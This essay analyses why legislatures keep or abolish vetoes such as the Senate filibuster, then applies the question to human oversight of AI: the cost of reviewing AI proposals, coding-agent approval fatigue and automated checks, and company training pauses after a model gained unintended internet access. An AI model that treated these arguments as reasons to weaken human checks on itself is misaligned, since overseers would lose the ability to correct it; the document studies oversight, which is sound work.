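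Sixty-nine of these priorities came from periods when one party held the presidency and both chambers. The party got most of what it wanted on 35 percent of them, some of it on 22 percent and nothing on 43 percent. That makes about 30 complete failures, which Curry and Lee traced to these causes:

| Where the proposal failed | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Senate filibuster, actual or expected | 33% |
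| One chamber passed a bill and the other did not, for other reasons | 23% |
| No committee in either chamber approved a bill | 23% |
| A committee approved a bill that never reached the floor | 13% |
| The chambers passed different bills and never agreed on one | 7% |

The filibuster caused one-third of the majority party's failures to pass legislation, and disagreement within the party caused the other two-thirds. In 2017, for example, Republicans tried to repeal Barack Obama's health care law through budget reconciliation, which Democrats could not filibuster. The repeal failed in the Senate, 49 to 51, because three Republicans voted no. If every proposal blocked by a filibuster had become law, the failure rate would have fallen from 43 percent to about 29 percent.

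That effect is substantial, though much smaller than many reformers expect, and the method may understate it. Weakening a bill to attract 60 votes counts as a partial success for the majority, even if the filibuster forced the changes. Leaders may also leave a proposal off their agenda because they know it would never get 60 votes.

Some of the failures that Curry and Lee blame on the majority are also debatable examples. In 2009 and 2010 Democrats held 59 or 60 Senate seats and wanted to pass a climate bill. Several Democrats from coal and oil states opposed it, so supporters needed three to five Republicans. If they were aiming for 60 votes, those numbers imply that they expected no more than about five Democrats to defect. A simple majority could then have passed the bill without any Republicans, so the Democrats' division was enough to stop it only because of the 60-vote rule. Fukuyama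 (2022), in *Vetocracy and Climate Adaptation*, blamed vetocracy for the failure of more recent environmental legislation.

Curry and Lee's figures only weakly support the idea that the filibuster produces compromise. The majority got part of what it wanted on 34 percent of its priorities when the parties shared control of the government, compared with 22 percent when one party had full control and the filibuster was often the minority's only veto. Compromise seems to come more easily when each party controls a chamber or the presidency and so has something to offer.

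The rate of complete failure was 51 percent under divided government and 43 percent under unified government, a difference small enough to be chance. Tsebelis attributes findings of this kind to the filibuster, which gives the minority party a share of power even under unified government. Curry and Lee attribute theirs to disagreements within parties, which occur whoever is in power. Both probably contribute, and only abolishing the filibuster would show how much each matters.

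### Whom the blocking senators represent

Critics often call the filibuster undemocratic because 41 senators from the smallest states could block a bill while representing about 11 percent of the population. But because Wyoming has as many senators as California, a Senate majority can also represent a minority of Americans, and a filibuster may then defend the side that represents more people.

To count how often this happened, Eidelson took every Senate cloture vote from 1991 to 2010 that failed with more than 50 but fewer than 60 votes in favor, and removed repeat votes on the same measure. He credited each senator with half of their state's population. This measures representation rather than public opinion, since millions of people disagree with their own senators.

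In 59 of the 173 successful filibusters, the senators who blocked the measure represented more people than those who wanted to proceed. All but two of the 59 took place under Republican majorities, because Republicans tended to represent smaller states. The blockers never came close to representing as little as 11 percent of the population. They represented 45 percent on average, and the lowest share was 32 percent, in a filibuster over abortions at overseas military hospitals.

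Evans (2024), in *Senate Countermajoritarianism*, extended the count to all cloture votes from 1917 to 2022. He included repeat votes and left out absent senators. He also looked at nominations after the rule change of 2013, to see which ones a minority might have blocked under the old threshold:

| Votes examined | Total | Opponents represented more people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eidelson: successful filibusters, 1991–2010 | 173 | 59 | 34% |
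| Evans: cloture votes that failed despite majority support, 1917–2022 | 570 | 153 | 27% |
| Evans: cloture votes on nominees with majority support but fewer than 60 votes, 2013–2022 | 441 | 102 | 23% |

The last row is the least certain, because under the old rule presidents might have chosen different nominees and senators might have voted differently. All 102 cases date from 2017 to 2020, when Republicans controlled the Senate and Trump was president.

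The filibuster therefore sometimes corrects for the Senate's bias toward small states, but two to three times as often it blocks the side that already represents more people. This is a poor record for a rule defended as democratic. Evans is nevertheless wary of claims of minority tyranny. From 1945 to 2022, the winners represented fewer people than the losers in only 3 percent of votes on passing whole measures. The minority exercises its power mostly by keeping measures from reaching such a vote.

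Eidelson proposes lowering the cloture threshold instead of abolishing it, and his lists of filibusters show why this could work. A threshold of 56 votes would have kept all ten filibusters in which the blockers represented the largest share of the population, since the other side never had more than 55 votes. It would have ended nine of the ten in which the blockers represented the smallest share. These are the most extreme cases, so in the rest the threshold would track the population each side represented less closely.

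### Bargaining before the vote

Bloch Rubin finds little evidence that filibusters prolong serious discussion of a bill's contents, though defenders often describe the filibuster as a protection for debate. Fukuyama complains that members of Congress address their speeches to activists instead of to one another.

A better defense is that the threat of a filibuster makes sponsors consult the other party before a bill reaches the floor. Such bargaining helped the National Voter Registration Act of 1993 get past a filibuster. The bill let people register to vote when they got a driver's license and required states to offer registration at welfare and unemployment offices. On March 16 a cloture vote failed, 59 to 41. Sponsors then made registration at those offices optional, and cloture succeeded the next day.

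Paul Wellstone, a Minnesota Democrat, objected that the change would hurt people too poor to own a car. In later negotiations with the House, sponsors restored the requirement for welfare offices but not for unemployment offices. The filibuster therefore had a lasting effect on the law, though a smaller one than the first concession would have had.

The concession also shows the weakness of this defense. Bargaining can reveal a real flaw in a bill, but the sponsors gave in because they were one vote short, and they would have had the same reason to do so if the minority's objection had been foolish.

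Large majorities on final passage are not good evidence of deliberation either. Evans points out that legislators who dislike much of a bill often vote for it because they think it is better than no bill.

Abolishing the filibuster might not produce better discussion. Parties already settle many of their disagreements in private meetings, and a majority that needed no votes from the other side would have less reason to discuss bills outside those meetings. Bloch Rubin expects abolition to give party leaders more power, as similar reforms did in the House. Individual senators would then have fewer chances to change a bill.

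### Who gains when nothing passes

Tsebelis declines to say whether policy stability is good in general, because people should want policy to be hard to change only if they like the existing policy. He calls this a tautology and is surprised by how often people ignore it. A veto therefore always favors the side that prefers existing policy, even when both sides have an equal right to use it.

The side that benefits from inaction can also gain more than it could win in a vote. In the minimum wage example, suppose the wage is $12, which is what the median senators want, and prices rise by 3 percent a year. After about six years, $12 buys only what $10 bought at the start. Throughout that time, 55 senators would vote to restore its value, but they cannot reach 60, so senators who want a lower wage get one without passing anything. Senate Democrats' attempt to raise the real minimum wage in 2013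 and 2014 is among the failures that Curry and Lee attribute to the filibuster.

Inaction sometimes favors liberals too. Filibusters defeated Republican efforts to restrict abortion in 2005–2006 and 2015–2016, and to limit medical malpractice claims in 2003–2004. But the protection is uneven, because reconciliation lets a simple majority pass tax cuts but not most new regulation.

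## When majorities abolish a veto and when they keep it

In September 2025, Republican senators used the nuclear option to confirm nominees in groups. Six weeks later President Trump asked them to use it to end the filibuster on bills, and John Thune didn't have the votes. The same senators could have used the same procedure, so its difficulty cannot explain why they refused.

### Two explanations for the filibuster's survival

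Eric Schickler and Gregory Wawro are the leading defenders of remote majoritarianism. They argue that a committed majority could have imposed majority cloture at any time since the nineteenth century, and that the filibuster survives because most senators want it to. Few scholars dispute that a majority has the legal power to do this. Smith disagrees with them about why the filibuster survives, but joined them in signing *What Senators Need to Know About Filibuster Reform*, a letter by Koger, Mann and colleagues, which notes that the Constitution gives the Senate the power to write its own rules.

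Schickler and Wawro cite the federal elections bill of 1890–91 as evidence. They say the Senate came closer to majority cloture then than at any other time, and that the attempt failed because Republicans lacked a firm majority for the bill itself. They also cite the Byrd rule. Senators could have moved toward majority rule just by leaving budget reconciliation open to unrelated proposals, but they voted unanimously to restrict it.

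Sarah Binder and Steven Smith argue instead that old rules make new ones hard to adopt. Their main evidence is the failure of every nineteenth-century attempt to restore the previous question motion. A majority that persisted against a filibuster put its other bills at risk. In testimony published by Brookings, Binder said that nineteenth-century leaders usually gave up for this reason and managed the Senate through unanimous consent agreements. On this view, the filibuster could survive even if most senators disliked it.

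In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *The Resilience of the Filibuster and its Myths* (2021), Binder also said that twentieth-century votes and debates often showed that a majority of senators favored majority cloture, but no majority favored imposing it by what senators now call the nuclear option.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Binder says that a minority blocked a more radical reform in 1917, but only about 40 of the 96 senators are known to have supported majority cloture, about nine short of a majority. The close vote in 1891 to set the elections bill aside could support either side, because the Republicans who defected may not have wanted the bill, or may have wanted to stop losing floor time to it. In the vote on the Byrd rule, senators may have been protecting the budget process from extraneous provisions rather than the filibuster.

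Remote majoritarianism is also hard to refute, because whenever a majority fails to change the rule, defenders of the thesis can say that the majority did not want the change enough. To test the thesis, we need senators who are willing to overrule the presiding officer but still oppose doing so to end the filibuster on bills. The Republicans of 2025 come close. They had just overruled the presiding officer twice without a defection, so most of them evidently had no objection in principle to the maneuver. They may still have thought that voters or colleagues would judge them more harshly for using it on bills, especially if they had promised not to.

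### Why neither side's threats worked in 2013

Binder, Smith and Anthony Madonna argued that majorities could always use the nuclear option but that the likely consequences, including possible retaliation by the minority, often deterred them. Senators ask for unanimous consent throughout the day, even to let committees meet after 2 p.m., and an angry minority could refuse every request. During the 2005 dispute over judges, Brookings' *This Battle Isn't New* pointed out that Democrats could also filibuster any other debatable measure. James Allen thought retaliation had worked in 1975. In remarks quoted by the R Street Institute, he said that if senators would "lie down, roll over and play dead", they could expect more such attempts.

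Schickler, Wawro and Gregory Koger stressed the opposite threat, arguing that minorities hold back because they know the majority can change the rules. The bargain of July 2013 fits this view well. Schickler and Wawro wrote that once Harry Reid showed he had the votes, Republicans gave in on the main issue and let Barack Obama's nominees through.

Four months later, Republicans were still blocking judges despite Reid's threat to change the rule, and he changed it despite their threat to retaliate. "All of us were wrong," Binder said of the two camps in 2021.

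Binder tried to explain the failure within days of the vote, in Good Authority (2013). Democrats no longer feared retaliation because they thought Republicans were already obstructing everything they could. Reid asked, "What could they do more to slow down the country?" Mitch McConnell may have underestimated how many votes Reid had, which would have been reasonable because several Democrats had long been reluctant. Binder also mentions commentator Jonathan Bernstein's theory that pragmatic Republicans were tired of conservatives attacking them for supplying the deciding votes for cloture. If so, losing the filibuster spared them those votes. Republicans did not shut the Senate down after the vote.

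Schickler and Wawro had warned in July that if the parties kept going to the brink, both would eventually miscalculate and the majority would use the nuclear option, even though most senators wanted to keep some obstruction. This is an important qualification to their thesis, because a majority can end up abolishing a rule that most senators would rather have kept.

Binder expected the 2013 vote to make later changes easier, and the changes of 2017, 2019 and 2025 support her view on nominations. But majorities have had 13 years to copy Reid's method for bills, and none has. Inherited rules probably explain much about the Senate before 2013, when nobody had shown that a majority could get away with lowering the cloture threshold. Remote majoritarianism better explains why bills have still needed 60 votes since then.

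### Future minorities, personal leverage and cover

If senators keep the filibuster by choice, they must get something from it. They most often say they will need it when they are in the minority. They also worry that one exception will lead to others. Schickler and Wawro thought this worry was why Democrats hesitated so long to end the filibuster for executive nominees. They predicted that a later Republican majority would come under irresistible pressure to use the same method to confirm a conservative Supreme Court justice or repeal Obama's health care law. Republicans did use it to confirm a justice in 2017. They tried to repeal the law through reconciliation instead, and failed because they were divided.

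The evidence that majorities keep the filibuster because they fear becoming the minority is weaker in the record than in senators' speeches. If this fear were decisive, the filibuster should be safest when control of the Senate changes hands often. Binder (2022), in *Marching (Senate Style) Towards Majority Rule*, instead connects growing electoral competition and partisanship to a weaker commitment to supermajority rules. Perhaps partisanship outweighs the fear, because it makes each party more eager to pass its program and more certain that the other party will abolish the filibuster anyway.

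One party may also have more to lose than the other from abolishing the filibuster. Binder thought Democrats would miss it once they were in the minority, since even routine spending bills now need the minority's agreement. But she saw a good deal of truth in the argument that Republicans can already get most of what they want by simple majority.

Schickler and Wawro put more weight on how the filibuster benefits individual senators. A senator who can hold up business can extract concessions from a president and draw attention to a favorite issue. This leverage is useful in the majority as well as the minority, so its value does not depend on which party senators expect to win the next election.

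Moderate senators often dislike a bill that most of their party supports, and the filibuster helps them avoid voting on it. As Schickler wrote for the Scholars Strategy Network, the 60-vote threshold lets them say that a majority vote was impossible. Binder adds that House members and presidents use the same excuse. A House member from a swing district can vote for a sweeping bill to please activists and assure moderates at home that the final version will be different. Presidents can avoid deciding whether to sign bills they partly oppose.

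The political cover that Senate rules give senators is hard to measure because it hides what they want. In 2021, eight Democrats voted against a waiver of the Byrd rule that would have let a pandemic relief bill include a $15 minimum wage. Binder could not tell whether they objected to bending the rules, to the wage, or to both, because a senator who privately opposed the wage could cite the rules instead.

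### How a leader's agenda power changes the choice

Joe Manchin defended the 60-vote threshold even though he was often the senator in the middle in 2021 and 2022. A senator in that position seems to have the most to gain from majority rule, since nothing could pass without that senator's vote. *The Manchin Paradox* (Krehbiel and Krehbiel 2023) explains this with a model in which senators first choose the voting rule and then vote on policy.

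In the model the majority leader decides what comes to a vote. Real leaders have some of this power because the presiding officer calls on them first when several senators want the floor, which lets them get in ahead of anyone who wants to offer a rival bill or amendment. Fong illustrates the argument with a Senate that is considering a raise in the minimum wage from $7.25 an hour:

| Group | Wage they want | Highest wage they prefer to $7.25 | Senators |
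|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme conservatives | $0 | None | 30 |
| Moderate conservatives | $10 | $11 | 15 |
| Moderate liberals | $11 | $12 | 15 |
| Extreme liberals, including the leader | $15 | $20 | 40 |

Under simple majority rule, the leader would like to propose $15, but only 40 senators would vote for it, so he proposes $12. The moderate liberals think this is too high, but they slightly prefer it to $7.25, and it passes with 55 votes. They would rather amend the bill to $11, and the 30 extreme conservatives would help them, but the leader does not allow the amendment.

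If the bill needs 60 votes, the leader also has to win over the moderate conservatives, who will not go above $11. He proposes $11, and it passes 70 to 30. The moderate liberals get the wage they most want. Everyone except the 40 extreme liberals prefers $11 to $12, so a proposal to abolish the filibuster would fail 60 to 40.

Gilson (2023), in *How Game Theory Explains Joe Manchin's Defense of the Filibuster*, gives a similar example about spending. The leader wants to spend $10 billion and Manchin wants $4 billion. Manchin would accept just under $8 billion rather than nothing, so under majority rule the leader proposes that amount. With the filibuster, the leader also needs a few Republican votes and has to come down to about $6 billion, which is closer to what Manchin wants.

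The result depends on who the leader is and how many moderates the other side has. If the leader were a moderate liberal, he would propose $11 under either rule. With two moderate conservatives and 43 extreme ones, the filibuster would block any raise, and Fong concludes that all the liberals would do better without the filibuster.

The moderate liberals, however, would gain very little. The leader chose $12 because they barely prefer it to $7.25. Fong also suggests that they might want to abolish the filibuster if the moderate conservatives refused to go above $9. With the preferences in the table they would not, because $9 is a real improvement on $7.25 and $12 hardly is. A leader who can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer keeps nearly all the benefit of majority rule for his own wing of the party. Krehbiel and Krehbiel, quoted by Gilson, write that "it is as if the pivotal voter never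 even played the game".

Some evidence supports this account. A 2006 study by Koger, cited by Fong and Krehbiel, found that senators far from the middle of their own party, in either direction, were less likely to support filibuster reform. The House's experience after 1890 also fits. Without the disappearing quorum, the majority's leaders had much more control over what passed, and Speaker Joseph Cannon, who took office in 1903, used that control against the progressives in his own party. The revolt that followed stripped the Speaker of much of his power over the agenda. Fong thinks moderate senators might likewise demand a weaker majority leader in return for abolishing the filibuster.

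But Senate leaders rarely have as much control as the model assumes. Reconciliation bills already pass by simple majority, so they offer a rough test of that assumption. In 2021 Democrats bargained over President Biden's main spending package for most of the year, and Curry and Lee describe moderates in both chambers making demands about its size and cost. Manchin could negotiate rather than just accept or reject a single offer. A pivotal senator who can bargain like this gains more from majority rule than the moderate liberals do in the example.

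The model also does not easily explain Manchin's vote in January 2022 against a filibuster exception for the Democrats' voting bill. He supported the bill, and the leader could not have used the exception to pass anything else. The model can explain his vote only if he expected the exception to be extended to other bills.

### The pivotal senator's decision as a sum

All these reasons can be put into one inequality. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, and none of the scholars above proposed it. The pivotal senator votes to abolish the filibuster if

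g − (1 − r)qL − v − c > 0

The letters stand for the following:

- g is what the senator gains now from bills that could pass without the filibuster.
- q is the chance that the other party later takes power.
- L is what the senator would then lose from bills that party could pass by simple majority.
- r is the chance that the other party would abolish the filibuster anyway.
- v is the value of the leverage and cover that the senator gives up.
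- c is the cost of breaking with established procedure, including any retaliation.

The future loss is multiplied by 1 − r because the filibuster will protect the senator later only if the other party leaves it in place. In the examples below, L is 12, v is 2 and c is 1:

| Situation | g | q | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president will sign the party's bills | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 − 6 − 2 − 1 = +1 |
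| The same, but the other party is likelier to win | 10 | 0.7 | 0 | 10 − 8.4 − 2 − 1 = −1.4 |
| The president will sign, and the other party would probably abolish the filibuster anyway | 10 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 10 − 1.5 − 2 − 1 = +5.5 |
| A hostile president will veto most of the party's bills | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 − 6 − 2 − 1 = −8 |
| A hostile president, and the other party is certain to abolish the filibuster | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 − 0 − 2 − 1 = −2 |

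In the first row the senator barely favors abolition, and a slightly worse election forecast reverses the decision. A hostile president matters much more. The last row resembles the choice facing Democrats in January 2027 if they are convinced that Republicans will end the filibuster as soon as it suits them. Even then, the senator should wait unless the immediate gain exceeds 3. Democrats who want to act at once could reply that forcing Trump to veto popular bills is worth that much alone.

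The two camps disagree partly about which of these terms are large. Schickler and Wawro think senators value their leverage and fear the other party's laws, which would make v and L large. Binder and Smith put more weight on c. Binder predicted that c would fall in 2013, and it did for nominations.

The gain g must be the pivotal senator's own, which may be much smaller than the party's. For the moderate liberals in the minimum wage example it is negative, so they would oppose abolition even if they never expected to lose an election. A party's gain can also be smaller than it appears. Curry and Lee found that Republicans failed to pass anything on four of their priorities in 2017 and 2018 because they disagreed among themselves, so abolishing the filibuster for bills would not have helped. But only the filibuster kept them from confirming Neil Gorsuch to the Supreme Court. This helps explain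 why many Republicans ended the filibuster for justices and defended it for bills in the same month.

In July 2013, Schickler and Wawro suggested that senators agree on new rules for each kind of business but wait until January 2017 to apply them. The delay would have removed the immediate gain from changing the rules. Since nobody could know who would be in power by then, senators would have had to weigh both the benefits and the dangers of majority rule. The Senate did not take up the idea, probably because the majority wanted its nominees confirmed that year.

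The inequality predicts that majorities will change the rules when the president belongs to their own party, because they gain most then. All the uses of the nuclear option in 2013, 2017, 2019 and 2025 fit this prediction. The test is easy to pass, though, because those changes concerned nominations, and a majority rarely wants to speed up the confirmation of an opposing president's nominees. Nobody can measure most of the inequality's other terms, so almost any single decision could be made to fit it afterwards.

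### The cases side by side

The table below compares the main cases. The entries for cost and for expected changes of power are rough judgments.

| Veto | Cost to those it blocked | Who could abolish it | Expected change of power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearing quorum, 1890 | High | A House majority | Soon | Abolished |
| Disappearing quorum, 1891–1894 | Low, then high | A House majority | Soon | Restored, then abolished |
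| Filibuster of bills, 1917 | High on one urgent bill | A Senate majority, by an untested method | Possible | Narrowed |
| Filibuster of bills, 1975 | High | A Senate majority, by a disputed method | Not soon | Narrowed |
| Filibuster of judges, 2005 | Moderate | A Senate majority | Possible | Kept under a truce |
| Filibuster of nominees, 2013 and 2017 | High | A Senate majority | Likely | Abolished |
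| Delay of nominees, 2019 and 2025 | High | A Senate majority | Likely | Narrowed |
| Filibuster of bills, 2022 | High | A Senate majority | Likely | Kept |
| Filibuster of bills, 2025–2026 | Moderate, since tax and some spending bills were exempt | A Senate majority | Likely | Kept |
| UN Security Council veto | High for other states | Two-thirds of UN members, including all five holders | None | Kept |
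| Liberum veto | Extreme by 1791 | Formally, the deputies unanimously; in practice, a confederation | None | Abolished |

Every veto that majorities abolished was seriously obstructing them at the time, but some vetoes that seriously obstructed majorities survived, so obstruction alone does not explain abolition. The Security Council veto survives because abolishing it requires the consent of the members who hold it. The prospect of a change of power explains surprisingly little. Such a change was likely in 2013 and 2017, when Senate majorities abolished the filibuster for nominees, and equally likely in 2022 and 2025, when they kept it for bills.

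Poland does not fit this pattern well, because its nobles found a way around a veto that was formally as entrenched as the Security Council's. Reading the rule that protects a veto is therefore not enough to determine who can abolish it.

The House in 1890 is evidence against the view that fear of the next election protects minority rights. The Republicans knew they might soon lose power, yet none of them voted against tabling the appeal. House members may have had less to lose than senators do, since the disappearing quorum gave an individual member little leverage.

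In 1975 the reformers had a large party majority and little reason to expect to lose it soon. They still gave up the precedent they had won, partly because their aims were modest. Wawro describes that precedent as the only one the Senate has set for majority cloture on rule changes at the start of a Congress.

The hardest case is 2022, when two Democrats refused to change the rules for a bill they supported. They therefore objected to the rule change itself or to what a later majority might do with it. If Democrats had held two more seats, filled by senators who agreed with the other 48, those objections would not have saved the filibuster for that bill.

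## Would a human veto over highly productive AI systems face the same pressure?

The vetoes that legislatures abolished had become a burden to somebody with the power to end them. Some researchers expect the same thing to happen to human control over artificial intelligence. With a human veto, people can refuse what an AI system proposes but cannot devise the proposal themselves. For example, a hospital manager might have to approve an AI system's staffing plan that he or she could not have drawn up. If the plans are usually good, refusing or delaying them usually leaves the hospital worse off, and a rival hospital that skips the approval avoids that loss.

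People can use such a veto at several points. They can approve or reject each action before the system takes it, which demands constant attention. They can let the system work and halt it if something goes wrong, which has little downside until they halt it. They can also refuse a major step, such as training a stronger model. That decision comes up only occasionally, but a single refusal may make a company lose its lead over its rivals. The pressure on these powers should therefore differ, as it did in 2026.

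### How competition could wear the veto down

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and governments without any sudden takeover by AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at decisions such as where to invest and how to run supply chains. A company that kept strict human oversight would fall behind one that handed control to AI, perhaps until it could no longer compete. Investors would prefer the companies that grew faster. Governments would feel the same pressure from rival governments, and Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 paper on competition between states, which says that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

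Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that limit AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. A rule that requires human oversight gives up some of the value AI could produce, and the more it gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it. If only some countries adopt such rules, the strongest economies may be in the countries where people have the least power. Poland-Lithuania is an early parallel, since its nobles' veto helped keep its army far smaller than Prussia's.

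They also explain why people might be unable to take control back. Governments have always needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave citizens some leverage even where they had no vote. Governments funded by oil revenue need taxpayers less and can more easily ignore them. If AI systems did most of the work, every government might be in that position, and citizens would have little leverage to defend any veto they still held.

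*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms behind this scenario and a similar one, and points out that such accounts assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans gradually lose power. That assumption matters because people who can interrupt progress still hold the most important veto. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that competition will deter anyone from using it. But this is a forecast, and they do not estimate how much oversight costs a company or how high the cost must be before the company abandons oversight.

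### What full review would cost

An example with invented numbers shows what the cost of a human veto depends on. Suppose an AI system makes 5,000 proposals a day, each worth $100, and one in 1,000 would cause H dollars of harm. People can check 50 proposals a day, and they catch half of the harmful ones they check.

If every proposal needs human approval, the company carries out about 50 a day and gives up the other 4,950, worth $495,000. Without any review, five harmful proposals a day would go ahead. With full review, the 50 that people check contain an average of 0.05 harmful ones, and people miss half of those, so 0.025 go ahead. Review prevents 5 − 0.025 = 4.975 harms a day, so it pays only if H is more than $495,000 ÷ 4.975, or about $99,500.

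The reviewers' judgment contributes almost nothing to this result, since they catch only one harmful proposal every 40 days. Nearly all the protection comes from the limit on how many proposals they have time to approve, which holds back thousands of others.

Higher output alone barely changes the threshold. With 50,000 proposals a day, full review would give up about $5 million a day and prevent about 50 harms, so H would still have to be about $100,000 to justify the review. The threshold is the value of a proposal divided by its chance of doing harm. A more productive system therefore makes the veto harder to justify only if each proposal becomes more valuable or less dangerous.

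The company's decision also depends on who pays for the harm. Suppose each harm costs $500,000, but the company pays only a tenth of that and strangers bear the rest. Full review then prevents almost $2.5 million of harm a day but saves the company less than $250,000. The company therefore gains by dropping the review, even though other people lose more than it gains.

In practice a company can also choose something between checking everything and checking nothing. Suppose software picks out the 50 most suspicious proposals each day, and these include four of the five harmful ones:

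| Arrangement | Value carried out per day | Harmful proposals carried out per day |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $500,000 | 5 |
| People must approve everything | About $5,000 | 0.025 |
| People check 50 at random and the rest go ahead | About $500,000 | 4.975 |
| People check the 50 that the software picks | $499,800 | 3 |
| The software blocks all 50 that it picks | $495,000 | 1 |

The software makes human review far more useful, because people now catch two harmful proposals a day, though they still approve the other two. Letting the software block all 50 costs another $4,800 and prevents two more harms, so it is the better choice if H is more than $2,400. Going back to full human approval would then cost $490,000 a day and prevent fewer than one additional harm, so it is worthwhile only if H is more than about $500,000, five times the original threshold. Good automated checks can therefore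 make AI safer while weakening the case for having people approve each action.

The example leaves out harms too large to repair. If one proposal in a million could destroy the company or kill thousands of people, average daily profit is a poor guide. That risk is a good reason to keep people in charge of a few very important decisions, but not to have them check thousands of routine ones.

### What users of coding agents do

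Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software for a user, provide the best evidence so far. One of the most widely used, Anthropic's Claude Code, originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. The main drawback, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, is that nobody can start a large task and walk away. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that the constant requests cause "approval fatigue," and people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

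Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users were approving 97 percent of these requests by the summer of 2026. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval switched off. About 62 percent of users had at some point switched approval off or told the program to stop asking about a type of command.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the automated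 check did equally well throughout.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check.

These results need some caution because Anthropic sells the product and benefits when people let it run longer. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. The real sessions may have differed in other ways besides the type of approval, and an AI model graded how harmful they were. But the experiment's result is too lopsided to dismiss, since the software blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the software had let through.

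On August 14, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Large business customers initially had to opt in. The program still asks for human approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic also advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The silent filibuster spread because blocking a bill became easy. With a coding agent, approving is easier than refusing, because it takes one keystroke and lets the work continue. A user who refuses mostly delays their own project. These users gave up their veto voluntarily, whereas Senate minorities lost theirs over nominees because a majority voted to remove it.

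Users kept supervising, however, and rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for whole tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which the website jc-aiwiki summarizes, found that new users let the agent work without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and the most experienced users in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They tended to step in when something seemed unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

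Some of the move away from approval may have little to do with trust. In a text that The Greek Courier reposted as *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic cautions that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have needed time to choose the setting they preferred. Even so, judging by the two sets of figures, users seem to have given up approving single actions and relied more on approving plans and stopping the work.

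This shift makes sense because people can check so little. If 5,000 actions a day belong to 25 larger tasks, the reviewers in the example cannot check the actions but could easily read all 25 plans. A plan may not reveal a dangerous step that comes up later, so people would still need the automated check and the power to halt.

### Pauses and waiting periods at AI companies

AI companies used their power to stop major steps several times in 2026, at considerable cost. In August, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused some of its training (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: a security incident involving another AI company, Hugging Face, and early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

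OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that companies should have to document a training run's safety before continuing any reinforcement learning (a kind of training by trial and error) on their most advanced models. It calls a full safety case, meaning a structured argument from evidence, an aspiration for now.

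A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies, though agreement might be difficult. The same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a commercial "race to the bottom" and called for slower progress.

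In November Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements, including risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. He recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic, which had gone public that month, adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei called an experiment that might grow longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) took the difference as a sign of how much pressure AI companies face from investors and competitors.

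Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). If so, a company that waited 90 days while its rivals did not could lose its whole lead.

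These decisions count against the idea that competition keeps any company from stopping. But each was brief, and the executives who made them could have reversed them. Amodei asked for much more restraint from the whole industry (60 to 90 days) than his company adopted alone (14 days), which fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues well.

Amodei's plan drew objections from people who wanted less regulation and from people who wanted more. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture," meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. After the September essay, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the November plan in *On Dario’s Second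 Pacing the Frontier Essay* but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate."

If Sacks is right, the limits might last longer than Kulveit and colleagues expect, because the leading companies would profit from them and defend them. The limits might then be better at keeping out new competitors than at protecting the public.

### Who could end a human veto

A human veto inside a company is easier to abolish than the filibuster. To abolish the filibuster, a Senate majority has to overrule the presiding officer in a public roll call, and a few reluctant members can stop it. In a company, a single programmer can switch off the approval requirement by changing a setting. A chief executive can shorten a waiting period without asking the people a dangerous model might harm, and those people may never learn of the change.

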